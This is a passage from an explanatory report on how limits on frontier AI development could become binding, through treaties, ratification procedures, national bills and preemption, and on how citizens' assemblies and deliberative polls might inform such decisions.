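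There is no neutral default for whether AI developers should need permission. Liberal societies generally allow whatever the law does not forbid, which favours development. But they do the opposite for new medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners, which nobody may sell or operate until a regulator has approved them. Patients sometimes die while a drug is under review, and governments accept this because an unsafe drug could kill more. Frontier AI looks more like these products if anything near Amodei's estimate is right, and more like ordinary software if LeCun is right, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about which default should apply.

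Reversibility partly resolves this problem. A society that waits can usually build the system later, but one that builds it and loses control cannot go back. When the danger is extinction, this favours a limit as the default, provided that waiting makes the system safer and the limit can be lifted. A permanent ban, or one with conditions nobody could meet, would lose most of this advantage. For people who will die in the meantime, however, the decision to wait is just as irreversible as losing control.

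No federal law in the United States currently caps frontier training, so development is the default. A company can start a larger training run without anyone else's approval, while supporters of a limit need a majority in Congress.

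## How treaties and laws limiting AI become binding

An act of Congress could cap training runs in the United States, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from continuing. Most people who want a lasting limit therefore want a treaty as well. Treaties become binding in stages, and a government can take credit for the early ones for years before it is legally required to do much.

### From a draft to an obligation

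If the United States, China and thirty other countries negotiated a treaty to cap frontier AI training, diplomats would agree on a text, mostly in private, and presidents or ministers would sign it. Each country would then put the text through its own approval procedure. Once it was approved, the government would declare the country's consent to be bound in a document called an instrument of ratification, and deposit it with whoever keeps the treaty's records, often the UN Secretary-General. The treaty would enter into force once enough countries had done this, but only for those that had ratified it.

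The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for treaties. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but American officials accept many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without ratification.

Signing a treaty creates a legal duty even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A country can end this duty with a letter, as the Bush administration did in 2002 for the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States had signed under President Clinton.

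It is unclear how much Article 18 would restrain a country with frontier developers. Lawyers usually read it as a ban on acts that would make the treaty pointless, not as a duty to start complying early. One more large training run between signature and entry into force would probably not make a cap pointless. Publishing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) might do so, because nobody could recall them. But the duty falls on the state, so a critic would still have to show that the government should have stopped the company.

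Negotiators also choose how many ratifications a treaty needs to take effect, and from which countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list of those that had nuclear reactors, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. Such a rule protects each country from giving something up while its rivals carry on, but it gives every country on the list a veto. A treaty that needs ratification by any five countries can take effect sooner, but it may not bind any of the countries that matter.

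A treaty in force binds states, but they usually have to pass laws before it binds companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the act applying its prohibitions to private persons until October 1998. Companies could train several generations of AI models during an eighteen-month gap like that.

Countries normally leave a treaty on the terms written into it. If there are no such terms, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Article 62 lets a country invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms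 what they still have to do. Finke suggests that this test might be met if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking those inside it. Parties opposed to the withdrawal could answer that they had all foreseen this possibility.

### Who approves a treaty, and where the public comes in

International law leaves the approval procedure to each country, and the differences are large.

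| Country and route | Who approves | Where the public can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| United States, treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, after which the president ratifies | Hearings, lobbying and Senate elections |
| United States, congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both chambers, and the president | The same, plus House elections every two years |
| United Kingdom | The government, unless the House of Commons objects within 21 sitting days | Pressing MPs to force a vote |
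| European Union | The Council, which represents national governments, in many cases with the European Parliament's consent | European elections, citizens' initiatives, and national procedures if member states must ratify too |
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, for important treaties | No formal point |
| Switzerland | The Federal Assembly | A binding popular vote on some treaties |

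In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. A congressional-executive agreement avoids the two-thirds requirement because Congress approves it by ordinary statute. Presidents have used this route for most modern trade deals, and Richard Nixon used it for arms control in 1972, when Congress approved a five-year freeze on Soviet and American missile launchers. But opponents in the Senate can still usually hold up a statute until 60 senators vote to end debate. A president can also make an agreement without Congress, but that would give the president no new power to order a company to stop training an AI model.

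British ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they lay the treaty before Parliament and may ratify it if neither House objects within 21 sitting days. If the Commons objects, a minister must explain why the treaty should go ahead, and a new period of 21 sitting days begins. The Commons can object repeatedly, so it could in theory block a treaty indefinitely, while the Lords can only force an explanation. But the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so opponents may never get a debate. Parliament has more control over a training cap, because the government would need an act to enforce one against companies.

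The European Parliament approved the Council of Europe's AI treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that headline, the EU had already signed the treaty in 2024, and the vote cleared the way for ratification.

EU citizens have two further ways to influence a treaty, both weak. A million of them can sign an initiative asking the European Commission to act, and in 2017 the EU's General Court ruled that organisers could use one to oppose a treaty still under negotiation, but the Commission may still refuse. Voters can also influence ratification in their own country when an agreement covers national powers and so every member state must ratify it. In 2016 Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine by 61% to 38% in an advisory referendum,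 on a turnout of 32%. EU leaders adopted a decision to meet some Dutch objections, and the Netherlands ratified the agreement in 2017.

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to decide whether the country joins or leaves important treaties. The committee could probably approve an AI treaty faster than any other body in the table. But voters do not elect its members directly, so other countries would learn little from its approval about what Chinese citizens think.

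Swiss voters have the most say over treaties, and they have also voted directly on technologies such as nuclear power. If a treaty contains important legislative provisions or requires new federal laws, opponents can force a vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and a majority of those voting decides. Joining a collective security organisation or a supranational community goes to a vote automatically and also needs a majority of the cantons. A treaty with a training cap, inspectors and criminal penalties would almost certainly qualify for the first kind of vote, though a rejection would keep only Switzerland out.

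Some legislatures and courts have also tried to stop presidents from withdrawing from treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not withdraw from the International Criminal Court without Parliament's approval. In 2023 the US Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court, but the Senate could insist on similar wording when it approves an AI treaty.

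### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to a table in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU has ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The treaty is not yet in force, so the slogan on a Council of Europe leaflet, "a global framework in place", overstates its status.

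The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so the convention needs four more. No EU country has signed separately, so the three from member states will probably come from countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. For example, if the fifth came on 15 November 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 March 2027.

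The rule counts countries, regardless of where AI companies are based, so the four still needed could be Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have fewer than 600,000 people. The convention would then be in force without binding the United States or the United Kingdom.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal, giving governments that sign it a reputation for supporting AI rules. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on his analysis, suggests two reasons for the delay in ratification. Domestic approval takes parliamentary time and legal checks, and ratification would also set up a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of member governments that could gradually develop shared expectations of what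 the vague text requires. The second reason matters for any AI treaty, because a government that accepts a broad principle may be much more reluctant to accept a body that interprets it.

Article 19, the treaty's one short article on public consultation, requires each party to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation "as appropriate". Governments must therefore try to consult the public. The Conference of the Parties may also hold public hearings, but neither provision gives anyone outside government a vote.

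The convention would not limit frontier training either. It excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size and usually stay outside the convention until it tested or released the model in a way that affected people. Article 16 comes closest to a limit, because it requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. But it covers uses of AI rather than training, and each government decides which uses are unacceptable.

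Governments also choose how to deal with private companies under the convention. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Any party can change its declaration later. The convention would be binding but easy to leave, because a party can withdraw on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

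### Draft treaties on frontier AI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example of the stricter texts researchers have written. It would ban human-level AI and the development of AI systems with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, and a party could leave on six months' notice. It could therefore take effect quickly, but possibly without any country that has a frontier developer. A planned international agency could adjust the cap, and could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

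Scher and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team whose thresholds the first section described, presented their draft agreement at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Because they doubt that a cap would hold without both superpowers, they make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus. Other parties may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them.

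This arrangement weakens ratification in every other country. If Brazil's Congress approved the agreement, the United States and China could later change the text without asking it again. By contrast, every party must accept an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention. The argument for a small Council is that it could act faster. A compromise might let the Council tighten or loosen numerical limits within a range that parliaments had approved, and send larger changes back to them.

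The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have no end date. A party could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording taken from earlier arms control treaties. But it would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

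They could do the same to a country that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, arguing that the danger may justify pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers would dispute that, because the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack. If the argument succeeded, a small country could hold a referendum on whether to help enforce the cap, but the cap would apply to that country whatever the result.

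Finke worries that a party could stay in an agreement for too long. He assumes that NATO members and China sign an agreement with a cap, while some weaker country remains outside and starts to catch up. He proposes four months' notice for withdrawal because the signatories would need to respond in time, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

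Finke's proposed agreement would last five years. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for lifting it, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more or end it. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, ozone and climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. His plan to set such criteria therefore has little precedent, though postponing them is probably wiser than guessing them now.

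Finke's limit lapses after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so deadlock would benefit a government that wanted to resume the race. It could sign the agreement, reject every proposed condition and wait. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, deadlock would keep the limit in place, because it lasts until the Council agrees to change it.

Neither plan gives the public a vote on the limit or on lifting it. Finke cites polls as evidence that public support is plausible, but only the signatories decide. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the public may receive detailed information about AI models if the agency's director thinks this could reduce the risk of extinction. Their conditions for resuming development, as Finke quotes them, include scientific consensus on controlling superintelligence, strong protection against misuse and a global project that proceeds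 cautiously. None of these requires public buy-in, the second condition in the Statement that their agreement is meant to carry out.

A country could still hold a public vote on joining as part of its own approval procedure, as Switzerland might. That vote would not apply to a later decision by the Council to raise the cap.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders announced his plan for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. He and Casar released the bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban. Companies that broke the rules could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

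The pause would end when the agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It has no end date, and ending it would not require approval from voters or scientists. Because the president would appoint the agency's head, an administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the agency unfinished, while one that liked AI could publish weak rules within weeks. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

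The bill's definition of superintelligence is unsettled. The bill's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, this might include some existing models. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors used a narrower definition at the launch, under which a system must exceed humans across most domains. Both definitions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity. Neither requires that a system resist being shut down, although earlier accounts of the proposal did. Because the bill carries prison sentences, the choice between "match" and "exceed" would matter a great deal to a developer.

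Sanders said "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His summary provides for an advisory board of experts but no public vote. Americans would have their usual say through Congress, and federal agencies normally have to invite public comments before issuing rules. People elsewhere would have no say unless their governments negotiated an agreement.

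The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Its sponsors want to prioritize it if Democrats win both chambers in the November midterm elections. Even then, they would need 60 senators to end debate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the launch that "we will only encourage superintelligence". A more modest approach has some Republican support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight.

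### When a higher government overrides a limit

Supporters of AI limits who cannot win at the federal level may turn to a state or a city, where they need fewer votes. But higher levels of government can override a limit that voters approve there.

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. Congress can say expressly that a federal law overrides state law, and courts can infer it if a company could not obey both laws or if federal rules cover a whole field. Congress could therefore replace a strict state cap with a weak federal one, or forbid states to regulate AI without setting any federal limit. In 2025 Congress considered the second option, a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Congress could also set a federal cap and let states set stricter ones.

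A president has weaker tools, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for federal funds they could withhold from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. The administration would still have to persuade judges and the states. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it does not override any state laws.

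An international agreement might give the president more power over the states, though the precedents conflict. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that the president could not, on his own authority, order Texas to comply with an international court's judgment. If a president agreed with China to let both countries train AI models up to some high threshold, a state with a lower cap could expect a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome.

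The reasons a state gives for a limit may decide whether the limit survives in court. California passed a law in 1976 that stopped new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law already controlled nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because it accepted that California was acting for economic reasons. By analogy, a state might be able to refuse data centres because of electricity prices or water use even if Congress took over AI safety. A cap that the state openly justified by the risk of extinction would be easier to strike down.

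Cities are even more exposed to being overruled, since most of their powers come from the state, which can take them away. In November 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, followed the correct procedure and banned fracking within the city by 59% to 41%. Six months later the state passed a law that took most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton's council repealed the ban.

### Whether ratification is too slow

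A parliament can spend a year on a treaty while developers release several new models. The Council of Europe's convention, which requires far less of governments than a cap on training would, has received one ratification in two years. Opponents can cite this record as evidence that a treaty would come too late, while supporters can use it to argue for skipping public approval.

Governments have ratified treaties much faster when they wanted to. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature. The three governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn, but the legal steps need not take long. Britain's 21 sitting days and Switzerland's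 100 days for collecting signatures could run at the same time. Most delay comes from governments that have not decided whether to be bound.

If 66 days is too long, Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets countries apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that the treaty had bound Russia during that period and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Applying a training cap provisionally would let inspections start while parliaments debated ratification.

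Provisional application lets a government take on treaty obligations before its parliament or voters have agreed to them, which defeats the purpose of seeking their approval. It is also fragile, because a country can end it by announcing that it does not intend to become a party, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A US president could apply a treaty provisionally only within the powers granted by existing law, and those are unlikely to include stopping a private training run for months.

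An interim moratorium under domestic law avoids that last problem. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American nuclear tests. Presidents extended it, and three decades later the country had still not resumed explosive testing, even though the Senate had rejected the test ban treaty. An informal pause is less reliable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series that included the largest nuclear test in history.

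If the United States adopted a moratorium without China, the size of its lead would limit how long the moratorium could last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone, and Finke puts the gap between the two countries' models at about seven months. On those estimates, there would be enough time for the legal steps of an urgent ratification, but not for a process as slow as that of the Council of Europe's convention, which has already taken two years. A joint moratorium could last longer if each side could check that the other had stopped.

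An interim limit does not remove the need for public approval, and its end date affects who has an incentive to seek that approval. Supporters can keep a limit that has no end date by never holding the vote, while opponents of a limit that expires after six months need only delay the vote until then.

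## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls before a decision

A government that froze frontier training for a few months could use the time to find out what the public would accept. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. But people answering an ordinary poll have no time to study the question.

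South Korea used a more careful process in 2017 to decide the future of two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on scrapping them. Once in office, he suspended construction for about three months, asked a random sample of citizens to study the question, and promised to respect their answer. At the start, 36.6% of the panel wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop it and 35.8% were undecided. At the end, when all 471 members had to pick a side, 59.5% chose to resume. Moon accepted the result and construction restarted.

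The process seems to have led undecided members to take a side more than it changed the balance between the sides. Among panel members who took a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57% in the first survey and 59% in the last, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). The paper also describes an attempt to repeat the exercise with AI agents built from the survey records of real respondents. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes, so a government cannot yet save time by replacing the citizens with a simulation.

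### How an assembly works

Serving on a citizens' assembly takes more work than serving on a survey panel, because members have to write recommendations as well as choose between them. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents an assembly that met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, over two weekends in November 2025.

The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random from French-speaking areas, and the organisers sent each a letter with a questionnaire. Only 734 people replied, and 177 of them, or 2.5% of the people invited, were willing and free to attend for all four days. Even compared with everyone who replied, these 177 were more likely to have a university-level education (about 49%, compared with 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7%, compared with 11%).

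Organisers correct for uneven volunteering with stratified selection. They set targets for characteristics such as age, sex, education and political position, then weight the lottery towards volunteers from underrepresented groups. In Lausanne, 37.5% of the 40 members selected this way had a university-level education and 8% were on the right.

Stratification works only for the characteristics that organisers measure and use. The Swiss questionnaire asked people what they thought of AI, but the organisers did not use the answers to balance the draw. The UK's 2020 climate assembly chose members partly by how worried they were about climate change. An assembly on a training limit would need to choose members partly by their opinion of the limit, or the losing side could reasonably claim that its opponents were overrepresented.

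Chance also matters in small groups. If 60% of the public supports a limit and members are drawn purely at random, an assembly of 40 has about a 13% chance of starting without a majority for the limit. With 100 members, the chance falls below 3%. Stratification helps a little if support varies with age or education, but a narrow vote among 40 people is weak evidence of national opinion.

Members next hear evidence, ideally from experts who disagree and whom both sides helped choose. They discuss it in small groups with trained facilitators, who stop confident speakers from taking over. In Lausanne, members agreed their own rules on speaking time and did an exercise on inequality before the main discussions. They identified eight groups of issues during the first weekend and cut these to five on the second. Smaller groups then drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, edited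 the wording on a large screen and voted on disputed points.

The last step is an official response, in which a government or parliament says which proposals it will adopt and why it rejects the rest. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as a separate stage that organisers should plan for. The Swiss organisers offered their assembly's 20 proposals as a basis for further work by academics and politicians, but no authority had promised to respond to them.

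In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, members answer a survey, read vetted briefing materials, talk in small groups, question competing experts and then answer a second survey. There is no drafting stage. Organisers often also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to help separate the effect of deliberation from that of outside news. For a poll on AI policy in October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

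Participants in deliberative polls often learn a good deal, and their average opinions can change substantially, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). Opposing camps can also move closer together on complex policy questions, though less so on symbolic ones tied to identity. AI limits still seem to be mostly a complex policy question, but a few election campaigns could turn them into a symbolic one.

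Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls suit different stages of ratification. A finished treaty needs a yes or a no, and a deliberative poll of several hundred people can estimate the public's considered answer better than a small assembly can. If nobody has yet decided what should count as safe enough to lift a prohibition, an assembly can at least draft a standard.

### Where organisers can tilt the result

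In 2019 the French government asked its climate convention how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Members could choose the means but were not asked whether the target was worth pursuing. An AI company could similarly ask an assembly how society should prepare for superintelligence, and a campaigner could ask one how long a ban on it should last. Neither assembly would be asked whether anyone should build superintelligence.

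The choice of experts can be just as important. In Lausanne, the main lecturer on both learning days was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and helped pay for it. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not have noticed if the lectures left out an argument they had never heard. They also reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI at the end. They may have learned that some of their fears were unfounded, or they may have absorbed their teachers' outlook, and self-reports from 39 participants are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

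Choosing witnesses fairly would be especially hard for an assembly on frontier AI. Most researchers hold neither LeCun's view nor Yudkowsky's, so giving each of them an hour would only look balanced. Dividing the time according to opinion in the field would mean deciding who belongs to it. Organisers could let each side pick its own witnesses and let members call others, which would at least make it harder for one person to control the evidence.

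Another weakness of deliberative polls is that members choose from options someone else has written, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. A poll that offered only a six-month pause or continued development with audits would have no suitable answer for the 30% of respondents in FLI's survey who wanted superhuman AI never to be developed.

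Even the rule for passing proposals upwards can favour one side. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with generative AI, then chose 447 people to deliberate online, according to Tang, the country's digital minister at the time. They sat at virtual tables of ten, and each table could pass on only ideas that all its members could accept. As a result, Tang said, "the most drastic proposals never rise above the table level."

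That rule suited a problem on which nearly everyone wanted action. But if 80% of people would accept a ban on superintelligence and 20% would not, the chance that a random table of ten contains no objector is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Only around five of Taiwan's 44 tables would then be able to forward the proposed ban, so a near-unanimity rule protects development when development is the default.

### From a recommendation to a binding decision

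Governments have tried several ways of connecting an assembly's recommendation to a binding decision.

| Case | What the citizens recommended | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004–05 | A new voting system, by 146 to 7 | Voters, with a 60% threshold | 57.7% yes, so it failed |
| Ontario, 2006–07 | A new voting system, by 94 to 8 | Voters, with a 60% threshold | 36.9% yes, so it failed |
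| Ireland, 2016–18 | Not keeping the constitutional ban on abortion in full, by 87% | Parliament, then voters by simple majority | 66.4% yes, so it passed |
| Ireland, 2020–24 | New constitutional wording on family and care | Government and parliament changed the wording, then voters decided | 32.3% and 26.1% yes, so both failed |
| France, 2019–21 | 149 climate proposals | The president and parliament | Mostly weakened or rejected |
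| Oregon, 2010 | Rejecting longer mandatory prison sentences, by 21 to 3 | Voters, after receiving the panel's statement | 57% yes, so the sentences became law |

Supporters of assemblies most often cite Ireland's vote on abortion. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge as chair spent five weekends on a subject that politicians had avoided for years. The members rejected the existing ban, and 64% favoured access to abortion without restriction as to reasons, which went further than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendations, and ministers published an outline of the law that would follow a yes vote. Voters then removed the ban by about two to one. Opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly probably did more to persuade politicians that a vote was safe than to persuade the electorate.

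The Irish government followed a later assembly's recommendation less closely. Its members wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the amendment put to voters in March 2024 said only that the state would "strive" to support it. Some disability campaigners opposed the amendment as too weak, while other voters disliked removing the old references to women in the home. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's own text. If citizens wrote strict conditions for resuming frontier training and a ministry then softened them, officials should not claim that the citizens had approved the new version.

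British Columbia did hold a public vote on its assembly's plan. The assembly's 160 members, a man and a woman from each electoral district plus two Indigenous members, worked for most of a year. The government had promised to put their proposal to a referendum but set the threshold for passing it at 60%. The plan won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and still failed. In a second referendum four years later, it got only 39% of the vote.

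In Ontario, 94 of the assembly's members backed a plan that nearly two thirds of voters then rejected. About a hundred people had learned about the issue in the assembly, while more than eight million were entitled to vote. Many voters had heard little about the assembly or its reasons, and the officials running the information campaign were careful not to argue for the plan. In 2008, Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues analysed surveys from British Columbia and found that voters there were more likely to support that province's plan if they knew that ordinary citizens had written it.

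French citizens had no such vote, although President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. He rejected three soon after receiving them, including a lower speed limit on motorways. The convention had wanted to stop domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but parliament reduced the threshold to two and a half. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged, altered or weakened 37% and rejected 53%. Ministers, who also counted partly adopted proposals, claimed a much higher share. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

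Macron's promise, like Moon's, had almost no legal force. The South Korean panel decided a single question with two possible answers, so nobody could have claimed to honour its decision while changing it. A limit on AI would probably contain dozens of definitions and exemptions, which would make it much easier to dilute. A legislature could reduce that risk by passing a law before the assembly meets that sets the date and threshold for the referendum and requires the assembly's text to appear on the ballot unaltered.

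In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a measure already on the ballot but has no part in writing it. The panel hears from both campaigns and writes a one-page statement of findings and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every household with a registered voter. In 2010 a sentencing measure passed even though the panel had opposed it 21 to 3. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that people who read the statement were much less likely to support the measure, but many voters had never heard of the panel. A similar review would suit a popular initiative on AI, because voters could read how fellow citizens judged both campaigns' claims and still decide for themselves.

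### What deliberating citizens have said about AI

AI companies have paid for most of the large public forums on AI, and they have asked mainly how their products should behave.

In 2023, Anthropic ran a consultation called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's. The company then trained a model on the results. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model's outputs were less biased in some areas than the standard model's. She adds that Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution for Claude without public input, relying on a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself.

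In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tested a consultation method in which GPT-4 turned points of public agreement into draft rules, experts and citizens revised them, and the public voted on the final version. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do.

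Meta has gone furthest with deliberative polls. Its first forum on generative AI brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots, according to *Science and Technology* from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory. A later forum, in October 2024, had around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000. The participants considered 19 proposals on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. They generally wanted agents to ask before remembering personal details and to be open about what they were doing.

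Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that people became more positive about AI during that forum. In several countries, many more participants saw benefits in AI afterwards, and fewer agreed that proactive agents were intrusive. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. But participants came to doubt that AI would make people less lonely.

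In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum with 503 people from the United States and India. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were at first wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but in discussion became open to it if the agent protected privacy or needed a person's approval before acting.

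Forums run by public bodies and universities have come closer to legislation, though not to a limit on AI development. The Stanford poll of October 2025 dealt with Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. Taiwan's assembly dealt with scams, and within months the country's parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers.

The Lausanne assembly set its own agenda, so its members could have proposed a limit. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly. After four days the members asked for a federal AI office, secure funding for AI research, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted to restrict AI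 systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but they did not propose a pause or a cap on training.

This might mean that people lose interest in a limit once they learn more, but it could also be because Switzerland has no leading frontier developer to restrain. The opening lectures also covered how AI works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects rather than the case for a halt, and members who never heard a specific proposal for a cap were unlikely to write one in an afternoon.

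None of these forums asked whether AI development should be limited, and no other deliberative forum is known to have put that question to a representative sample. The shift towards AI in Meta's forum and in Lausanne is a poor guide to how people would answer, because someone can come to like chatbots and still oppose superintelligence. A government could find out fairly cheaply by convening a forum on the question. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society in the UK, which could consider the question if its mandate allowed.

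### What authority the proposed bodies would have

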